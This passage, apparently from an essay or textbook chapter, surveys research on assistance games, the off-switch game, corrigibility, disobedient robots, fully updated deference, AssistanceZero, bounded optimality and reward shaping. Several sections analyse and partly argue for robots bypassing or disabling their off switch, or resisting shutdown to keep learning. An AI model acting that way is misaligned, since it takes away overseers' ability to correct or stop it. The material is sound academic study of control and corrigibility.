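The shared reward is the person's, so the robot in this game aims to get coffee for a person who wants it. A robot that watched someone every morning and copied their reward function would want coffee for itself.

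The robot starts with a prior $b(\theta)$ and treats each of the person's actions as evidence:

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s; \theta),$$

where $\pi_H(a_H \mid s; \theta)$ is the probability that someone who wanted $\theta$ would take that action. The robot can't do without this model of the person, since many objectives fit the same behaviour.

Given a model of the person, the robot's best response is the policy that maximises

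$$E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\Bigr],$$

averaged over $\theta$ as well as over events. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs only the current state, $\theta$ on the person's side, and the robot's current belief. The robot can forget how it arrived at that belief.

The rules don't require the person to teach the robot, but teaching often leads to a higher reward. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$.

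Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. Suppose also that the robot starts with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it sees two paperclips and assumes the person is acting as they would alone, it will estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses the person 0.04 at first but gains them 3.2 later. People who know that a robot is learning from them therefore have a reason to act differently than they would alone, and a robot that doesn't allow for this will misread them.

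### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective changes this. The robot in the game can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the action or press the switch.

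Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers on the kitchen floor. Throwing them out is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −10 if the owner needs them. The robot gives "rubbish" a probability of 0.6, so acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

If the owner never makes a mistake, the papers go out when they are rubbish and stay when they are not. Waiting is then worth

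$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The owner's decision is free information, and by Good's theorem free information does not lower expected value.

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether or not the papers are rubbish. Waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e.$$

With an error rate of 10 per cent, waiting is worth 5. At 40 per cent, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40 per cent, the robot does better to act without waiting for the owner.

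The threshold depends on how sure the robot is. If it gives "rubbish" a probability of $p$, where $p$ is at least 0.5, and the owner's error rate is $e$, waiting beats acting at once by $10(1 - p - e)$. The robot therefore waits only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 90 per cent sure tolerates an error rate of up to 10 per cent, and a robot that is certain waits only if the owner never errs.

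For any belief about the action's value $U$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that when people are fallible, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

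The person's decision has to depend on whether the action is good. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would have good reason to disconnect the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to give the toddler an off switch. Delay also makes waiting less worthwhile. If waiting for the owner to come home reduces the payoff by one point, the robot with the papers tolerates an error rate of 30 per cent instead of 40.

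Making a robot less sure of itself can make it defer when acting would be better. Suppose the owner is wrong 45 per cent of the time and a designer lowers the robot's probability that its action is good from the correct 0.6 to 0.5. The robot now values acting at 0 and waiting at 0.5, so it waits. At the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting only 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find, in a simulation of robots built for a population of customers, that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the true posterior. The loss from adding uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

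All of this assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise what the person wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes that as a difficult open problem in itself. ("Corrigible" is the usual word for an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

### Robots with the wrong beliefs

Suppose the household robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to the papers being rubbish, when the correct figure is 0.6, and the owner is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The robot correctly calculates from its estimate that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it throws the papers out without asking. Acting yields 2 on average, whereas waiting would have yielded 5.

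Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of an error in the reward function. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because both values are above 1. In 5 per cent of cases the robot has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so it loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative and the game is not worth playing.

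An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot values continuing at 2 or 54 and shutting down at 0. It therefore continues, whatever a shutdown instruction implies about $\theta$.

Carey then makes the robot obey shutdown instructions automatically, without calculating whether it should. The person can now recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, which brings the expected value to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the automatic rule doesn't stop the robot from planning around it. If there is a route that avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it and the loss returns. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large enough reward leads working robots to shut down too. Setting the reward to whatever the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off,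 but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

Carey points out that an off switch is meant for when everything else has failed. In an assistance game, the switch works only if the prior and the reward function are right, in which case people need it much less. It would be safer to depend on one small component that engineers can check.

A milder version of the same problem arises with ordinary instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and decides each time whether to follow them. If its model of the person is correct, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. This advantage comes only from disobeying, and in the long run the robot follows an order only when the order is best by the person's own preferences.

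In their simulations, the value of an action is a weighted sum of ten features, and the robot has to learn the weights. A robot that leaves out some of the features disobeys too often and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys. For example, suppose a robot vacuum assumes that its owner cares only about dirt and battery life. The owner orders it to use a quiet setting that picks up less dirt and drains the battery faster. The robot sees no reason for anyone to want this, so it treats the order as a mistake. If it had also considered noise, it would have obeyed.

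Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order had it come first. A robot that picks the weights that best explain its orders should nearly always follow a first order, because no earlier order contradicts it. If the robot would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing features, and it goes back to obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

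The test uses a cruder method than Bayes' rule, one that ignores the prior. This method has another advantage. If the robot is wrong about how error-prone the person is, its estimates of the weights all grow or shrink in the same proportion, so it still ranks the actions in the same order. The same mistake can change the choice of a robot that uses Bayes' rule, because the assumed error rate determines how far the orders outweigh its prior. A designer who doubts the model may therefore do better with the cruder method, even though Bayes' rule is best when the model is correct.

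### When each knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant, but a capable machine may well have information that its user lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give both players private information and find that the robot should sometimes bypass the switch, even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot's beliefs are correct.

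In their main example, an assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

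If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. A user with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees, so the policy is worth 1 overall. The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code then contributes (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and modern code contributes 5/4, since users with version 1.0 refuse it, for a total of 1.75.

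Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the user sees only the first digit, the best assistant always asks, and the expected value is 1. If the user can see the whole version number, the best assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, which raises the expected value to 4/3. Always asking would give this user only 7/6.

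Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, always deferring is again among the best policies. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more to the set can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores what the assistant's question reveals. Giving this user more information can make the outcome worse, so the assistant may have reason to prefer a less informed user.

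These examples are consistent with the argument for ideal agents, because the assistant that bypasses the switch is taking the right action and the user is better off on average. But they show that an agent that does the right thing does not always leave the decision to people. They also assume that both players know the structure of the game, and an assistant that is wrong about the payoffs would bypass the switch just as readily.

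### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the owner of the papers errs 10 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 5. If the robot could search the owner's files and find out for certain what the papers are, deciding for itself would be worth 6. The owner might press the switch by mistake during the search, so the robot would do better to disable the switch first.

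Critics of the approach call this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a very capable agent has three equally likely hypotheses about what people want. The ideal plan for each is worth 100 if that hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise. If the agent shuts down, people will achieve an outcome worth 60 by themselves, whichever hypothesis is true. Acting on a guess has an expected value of about 33, so the agent would rather shut down than guess. But it could also stay on, study people until it knows which hypothesis is true, and then carry out the ideal plan, which is worth 100. It therefore resists shutdown, as an agent with a fixed objective would.

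A designer might try to remove this option by making the agent believe that it cannot learn the objective by observing people, but then the agent can't learn anything from someone pressing the switch either. Even if people do reasonably well under all three hypotheses, a very capable agent could probably do better under all three. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help, because the agent maximises the average of the remaining objectives as if that average were a known objective.

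The researcher Ivan Vendrov replies that the agent in this example may be right to resist. If one of its three hypotheses is true and its beliefs are correct, shutting it down would leave people with 60 instead of 100 by their own standards. If the true objective is not among the three, the agent would settle on a false one, expect 100, and deliver something that might be terrible. Vendrov sees this as a problem of misspecified priors and also a commercial problem, since developers may select systems more for acting effectively than for holding true beliefs. Neither problem is specific to deference. However, Vendrov largely accepts a complaint by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that uncertainty about the objective only moves the difficulty of alignment into the other parts of the design.

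Christiano agrees that the problem goes away if the agent would reach the right answer with unlimited data. But many researchers expect that it would not, because its prior will be wrong or because the data cannot identify human values. They became interested in corrigibility because it might remove the need to ensure that the agent would reach the right answer. Christiano takes the argument from updated deference to show that uncertainty about the objective cannot remove that need.

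Vendrov's reply correctly applies the proof about ideal agents to the decision to shut down, but it also shares the proof's premise that the agent's beliefs are correct. Christiano's point concerns what happens without that premise, which is when people most need the switch to work. The remaining dispute is about how good the prior has to be, and by when. Christiano doubts that realistic uncertainty about human wishes would lead an AI to kill everyone, since people so obviously oppose that. As Christiano understands Stuart Russell's view, the problem may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science may improve fast enough to keep the available priors good enough for the AI of the day. If designers obtain such a prior, they could update it on human behaviour and inspect the result before a powerful agent acts on it.

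### Computing a good assistant

Even with a correct prior, computing the robot's best response is difficult because the robot must plan over its own future beliefs as well as over states of the world. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person already knows the objective. However, the games that researchers could solve stayed small.

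In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

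When trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

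AssistanceZero separates learning about the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan ahead. The network learns by playing with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues built several of these from recordings of five human players. The best combined imitation with planning, while those that only imitated the recordings built too slowly and those that only maximised reward built much faster than real people.

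They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on the way companies train chatbots and coding tools. One predicts what the person would do next, and the other also learned from an expert human helper. With the same simulated person, the average results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
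| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an actual expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several noticed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

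This is good evidence that a bounded agent can approximate the best response in a game with an enormous number of goals, but weaker evidence about safety, because the prior was close to correct. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, and the designers knew exactly how to score a block.

Fast algorithms have limited guarantees in games without such convenient structure. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that repeats many times with changing preferences. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies to choose from. Their algorithms avoid searching through all of them, and over time achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair would have achieved.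 They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. This limit applies to the worst case, so particular games may be much easier. The 63 per cent guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm, which real users are unlikely to do.

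In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a game simple enough to solve in one step. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The goal could be to put both new blocks at the side, or to put one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, and the robot gives this goal a prior probability of $b$.

The person places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would do this half the time, so the robot's posterior is

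$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.25, the posterior is 0.4, and the robot completes the wrong shape by placing its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes sure that the goal is the mixed shape and places its block at the side. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the person cannot get the right shape.

The solution is for the robot to assume that the person considers how it will interpret each move. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would do better to start on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. A block at the side therefore indicates the other goal, and the robot places its own block there too. With a perfectly rational person, this works for any $b$ above zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is optimal whenever each goal has its own distinguishing actions and the person loses nothing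 by using them. But a person who wants the mixed shape and doesn't know the convention may start at the side, and the robot will then confidently build the wrong thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

People may also be unable to judge what an assistant offers them. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts or rejects proposed changes, for example to a piece of code. The probability of acceptance is

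$$\sigma\bigl(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\,g(d)]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $\Delta V$ is how much the change would improve things for the user, $d$ is its size, and $g(d)$ grows with the effort of checking it. The number $\rho$ measures how much that effort puts the user off, and $\kappa$ how decisively the user responds.

To learn $\rho$, the assistant should propose a change the user will probably reject. The response to a tiny change reveals little about $\rho$ because the change is easy to check, and the user will almost certainly reject an enormous one whatever $\rho$ is. In one example, where a change of size $d$ has value $d$ and takes effort $d^2/2$ to check, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2. The most informative change is about size 3, and the user accepts it about 17 per cent of the time. In simulations where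 the effort of checking was the main obstacle, an assistant that planned for what it would learn from each response did better than one that considered only the next step. An assistant whose model left out this effort would interpret rejections as evidence that the user disliked the changes.

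## Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Thinking takes time and energy that an agent could have used to act. An ideal agent thinks without using either, and if its beliefs are correct, no other reward would make it do better than the designer's own. A limited agent given the designer's reward can do very badly. In one experiment, such an agent did far worse than one that moved at random. The designer can often get better behaviour from a limited agent by giving it a different reward that allows for its limits, but that reward can do harm once those limits change.

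### The cost of thinking

Suppose a robot vacuum knows a route around the furniture that would earn 5 points. If it planned for ten seconds, it might find a better one, but planning drains the battery, so it has to decide whether to plan. To decide well, it has to estimate how much it would gain from planning, and making that estimate drains the battery too. It could first work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that is another calculation. If an agent had to justify every calculation this way, it could never begin one, because each would require another before it.

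I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected value after allowing for the costs of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian apply this idea to a chess program with a fixed time for each move. The program should examine the set of positions that leads it to the best move, out of all the sets it has time to examine. But choosing which positions to examine may be harder than choosing the move. The ideal set might be three positions that happen to point to the right move, and it is hard to see how a program could pick them out without already knowing the move.

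Real chess programs use rough rules to decide how far to look ahead. These rules work well enough, but Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think they are optimal in any sense.

### Judging programs instead of actions

Their solution is to stop asking which action or which calculation is best, and to ask which program is best. For a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities, the best program is

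$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ contains every program the machine can run. $V$ is the expected value, by the designer's objective, of everything that happens when the machine runs program $l$. An agent that runs the best program is bounded-optimal.

This stops the regress because a program can run a calculation without first working out whether it is worthwhile. It calculates for as long as its instructions specify, and its score already reflects any loss caused by delay. Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. No program on it can play perfectly in the time allowed. But 8 megabytes is about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is finite, and at least one must have the highest score.

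Russell and Subramanian also find the best programs for some simple tasks, such as sorting mail. A machine reads the address on a letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It has several procedures for reading addresses, each with a running time and an average score. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and scores 0.4, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and scores 0.8. The best program depends on the kind of time pressure:

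- If the next letter always arrives after a fixed time, the best program runs the highest-scoring procedure that finishes in time. That is the quick one if the machine has 4 seconds and the slow one if it has 5.
- If there is no deadline but every second costs the same amount, the best program runs the procedure with the highest score after subtracting the cost of its time. The slow procedure is better as long as a second costs less than 0.1.
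- If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine notices it arriving, the best program runs the quick procedure and then the slow one. This averages 0.52, compared with 0.36 for the quick procedure alone and 0.40 for the slow one alone.

In all of these cases, the designer, not the machine, decides beforehand how long the machine will think. The designer must then search for the best program, which may be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian admit they cannot yet name the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer. For most tasks, designers can use bounded optimality to judge agents but not to build them.

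Limits can also change what the best behaviour is. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. If two unlimited players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect. But Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players' memories are small enough relative to the number of rounds.

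The definition of bounded optimality puts no conditions on what the program contains. The designer's objective only scores the program from outside, so the program could pursue a different objective if that leads to a higher score.

### Choosing a reward for its effects

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of an agent's reward as an optimisation problem. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes it as

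$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} E\bigl[U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\bigr].$$

Here $G(R)$ is an agent with reward function $R$, and $M$ is its environment. The history $h$ records everything the agent observes and does there, and $U_O(h)$ is the value of that history under the designer's objective. In principle, the designer gives the agent each reward function in the set $\mathcal{R}$ in turn, watches what it does, and keeps the one that leads to the best results. A reward chosen this way is an internal reward. It need not describe the designer's goal, as long as an agent that pursues it tends to achieve that goal.

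If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the designer's own reward, the best internal reward in $\mathcal{R}$ does at least as well as that reward, since the designer could always choose it. This leaves open when another reward does better.

Singh and colleagues were thinking of evolution, which in effect selects animals for reproductive success but gives them other motives, such as hunger and curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. In one of their simulations, an agent lives in a grid with a box in each of two corners, and the corners differ from one life to the next. Once the agent opens a box, it has to eat at once, before the food escapes. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats. In one version, a life lasts 20,000 steps, and the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000.

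Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 when it had just eaten, −0.01 when it had just opened a box, and −0.05 at all other times. Opening a box was therefore worth 0.04 more than doing nothing. The agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes, which did not yet improve its fitness. When the food arrived, the agent already knew where the boxes were and how to reach them. Some other rewards made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time, but then it did not stop to eat.

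### When a different reward can help

To show when an internal reward can help, Sorg and colleagues compare six kinds of agent. "Settings" in this table means everything about an agent except its reward, such as how far ahead it plans:

| Agent's reward | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own | A | B | C |
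| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

The designer's objective measures the success of all six agents. Each does at least as well as the one to its left and the one above it, because its designer had more options to choose from. The central conjecture is that E often does better than B. If so, a good internal reward would recover part of the gap between B and C, which is the performance the agent loses through its limits.

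The paper states the conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward as "no performance difference between E and F", which appears to be a slip. E is bounded and F is not, so if they always did equally well, a good reward would make up for every limit. The paper's experiments show that it does not. Sorg and colleagues argue that unbounded agents can already maximise the designer's reward, which gives reason to expect no difference between C and F, the two unbounded agents. Sorg's thesis makes the claim about those two agents, using new letters for them.

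In this form, the claim follows from the definitions. Without limits, the possible settings include every way of responding to every history. At least one of these settings is best by the designer's objective, and C already has it, so F cannot do better.

"Without limits" therefore applies to an agent's beliefs as well as its computation. C has the best settings for its actual environment, so it acts as well as an agent with correct beliefs would. An agent with unlimited computation but a false model of the world still counts as bounded in this scheme, and a different reward may help it a great deal.

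### A bird looking for worms

Sorg and colleagues tested their central conjecture on a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors that connect only at the left-hand end. There is always one worm, at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

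In the first experiment the bird can see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The longest trip, from one outer corridor to the other, takes eight steps, made up of six moves, one step to eat the worm and one more before the reward arrives. A bird that plans eight steps ahead can therefore always find a route. A bird that plans only four steps ahead will often be too far away, and every plan it considers will appear to earn nothing, so it moves at random and is slow to get out of dead ends.

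The internal reward adds a bonus for novelty:

$$R(s, a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

The first term rewards the bird for having just eaten. In the second, $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in situation $s$. The fraction in brackets is 0 when $c$ is 1, 0.5 when it is 2 and 0.9 when it is 10. This gives a bird that cannot see a way to the worm a reason to leave the places it has just visited. It explores the corridors fairly systematically until the worm comes within range of its planning. The bonus does not fade over time, which suits a world where the worm keeps moving.

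Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ at each planning depth. At a depth of 0, the bird does not plan, so its reward makes no difference. From a depth of 8 onwards, the designer's reward was already optimal. At the depths in between, the best internal reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead would have.

In the second experiment the bird can plan as far ahead as necessary, but it cannot see the worm until it is standing on it. It also has no memory of where it has looked. Its model treats what it observes now as a complete description of the world, so it cannot represent the fact that it has just found a corridor empty. The averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps were:

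| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bird with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Bird that moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Bird with the best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded bird | 0.1153 | about 23,000 |

The bird with the designer's reward tends to get stuck, exploring the same place again and again. Its model keeps predicting that there might be food nearby, although a bird with a memory would know there was none. Its reward states exactly what the designer wants, and it has all the planning time it can use, but it does about 700 times worse than a bird that moves at random because its model is misspecified. More computation would only make it plan more exactly with the same wrong model.

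The best internal reward puts a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. It makes the bird move on, even though the bird's model still cannot predict where the worm is. The unbounded bird still does better because it remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal and can skip them.

In a third experiment, the bird's model is wrong only in places. The short route to the worm runs through a dark room with two squares that the bird cannot tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps going in and coming out on the same side, expecting that it will sometimes come out on the other. It eats 0.0138 worms per step. The internal reward penalizes the bird for entering situations where its model's recent predictions have been wrong, and gives it a small bonus for trying things it has rarely tried, so that it builds a model to begin with. With this reward, the bird walks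 the long way round and eats 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 eaten by the best possible bird that avoids the dark room.

Sorg remarks that an unbounded bird would probably walk straight through the dark room. A good internal reward makes the bounded bird avoid that route, which is only good for birds with better models. A good internal reward therefore does not always make a bounded agent behave more like an ideal one.

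The penalty for bad predictions also worked in a world where a fan blows the bird away from the worm. The best weights for each world did nearly as well in the other, which suggests that they suit the bird's weakness and not just one grid. This evidence is modest because the two worlds are very similar.

### Why novelty is worth rewarding

An ideal agent needs no bonus for novelty, because the expected value it calculates for an action already includes the later benefit of whatever it would learn. Common learning algorithms leave this benefit out, and a bonus can substitute for it.

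Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make this precise by dividing the value of an agent's situation into two parts. Let $s$ be its physical state, $h$ everything it has observed, $h_0$ what it had observed at the start, and $V$ the return that an optimal learner would expect. Then

$$V(s, h) = \bigl[V(s, h) - V(s, h_0)\bigr] + V(s, h_0).$$

The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much better off the agent is because of what it has learned. The other part is the value of opportunity, which is how good the physical state would be for an agent that had learned nothing. A novelty bonus is a proxy for the value of information, and a bonus for being close to a goal is a proxy for the value of opportunity.

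A bonus misleads an agent when it is a poor guide to these values. An agent that earns a bonus for observations it cannot predict may keep watching a television that changes channels at random, even though nothing it sees there helps it earn more reward. Rewarding correct predictions instead can lead the agent to sit in front of a blank wall, where its predictions are always correct.

Sorg derives a novelty bonus for an agent that has a proper Bayesian posterior over the worlds it might be in, but would take too long to plan for all of them. The agent instead plans as if their average were the real world, which gives it no reason to explore because it treats its uncertainty as settled. The bonus is based on the variance of the posterior, which is large where the agent still has a lot to learn. With the right weight on this bonus, the agent provably performs nearly optimally after a bounded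 amount of experience.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Designers also add rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. It can go wrong even in simple cases. Sorg describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small bonus for riding in the right direction but no matching penalty for riding in the wrong one, so it rode in circles.

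Ng, Harada and Russell found a general solution in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Over a path of $T$ steps, all the potentials except the first and last cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

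Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and there is no discounting. The bicycle gains 10 points by riding 10 metres closer and loses them by riding back, so a full circle earns nothing. With discounting and bounded potentials, the term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as the path gets longer. The bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment.

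The bonus does change the behaviour of an agent that looks only $T$ steps ahead, because $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ has not yet shrunk to zero. Sorg proves that adding such a bonus is equivalent to scoring the states at the end of the search, as Shannon's chess program does. If the potential of every state were $V^*(s)$, the best long-run value attainable from it, the agent would need to look only one step ahead. It would choose the action with the highest

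$$E\bigl[R + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr] - V^*(s),$$

which is the optimal action. But finding $V^*$ usually takes the very computation that the agent lacks. Designers make do with rough estimates, and errors in beliefs about value cause problems of their own when an agent optimises them hard.

A potential-based shaping bonus is safe because it makes no difference to an agent that plans without limit. For the same reason, it doesn't help the bird with no memory. The 1999 result holds in every environment, including the false one described by the bird's model, where the bird already plans without limit. The bonus would therefore leave the bird's best plan unchanged, and the bird would keep exploring the same place. To make it move on, the designer has to change which plan is best according to the bird's model.

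Sorg finds that potentials can also be inadequate for planners that sample possible futures at random. These planners make errors all along a path, while a potential affects only the value of the path's end. In the board game Othello, a more flexible reward did better than a potential when the agent planned 16 moves ahead, but not when it planned 2 or 32 moves ahead.

### Shaping an agent that is still learning

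A potential that depends only on the physical state cannot reward an agent for learning something. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the agent's whole history:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

For example, $\phi$ could be the number of different levers an agent has tried. The potentials cancel as before, but the result now applies to ways of learning. A way of learning is optimal if it earns the most reward on average over the environments the agent might face, after counting the reward it gives up while exploring. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form never changes which ways of learning are optimal, and that no other form guarantees this.

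Lidayan and colleagues tested the result on agents that had ten pulls to divide between two levers. One lever gave a reward 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, but the agents did not know which was which. The program that trained them to find a good strategy at first produced agents that explored too much. The researchers then added a potential equal to the number of times an agent had pulled the first lever that gave it a reward. Training became faster and still reached the optimal strategy. When they gave the same number directly as a reward, training settled on agents that stuck with the first lever to reward them, even when it was the worse one.

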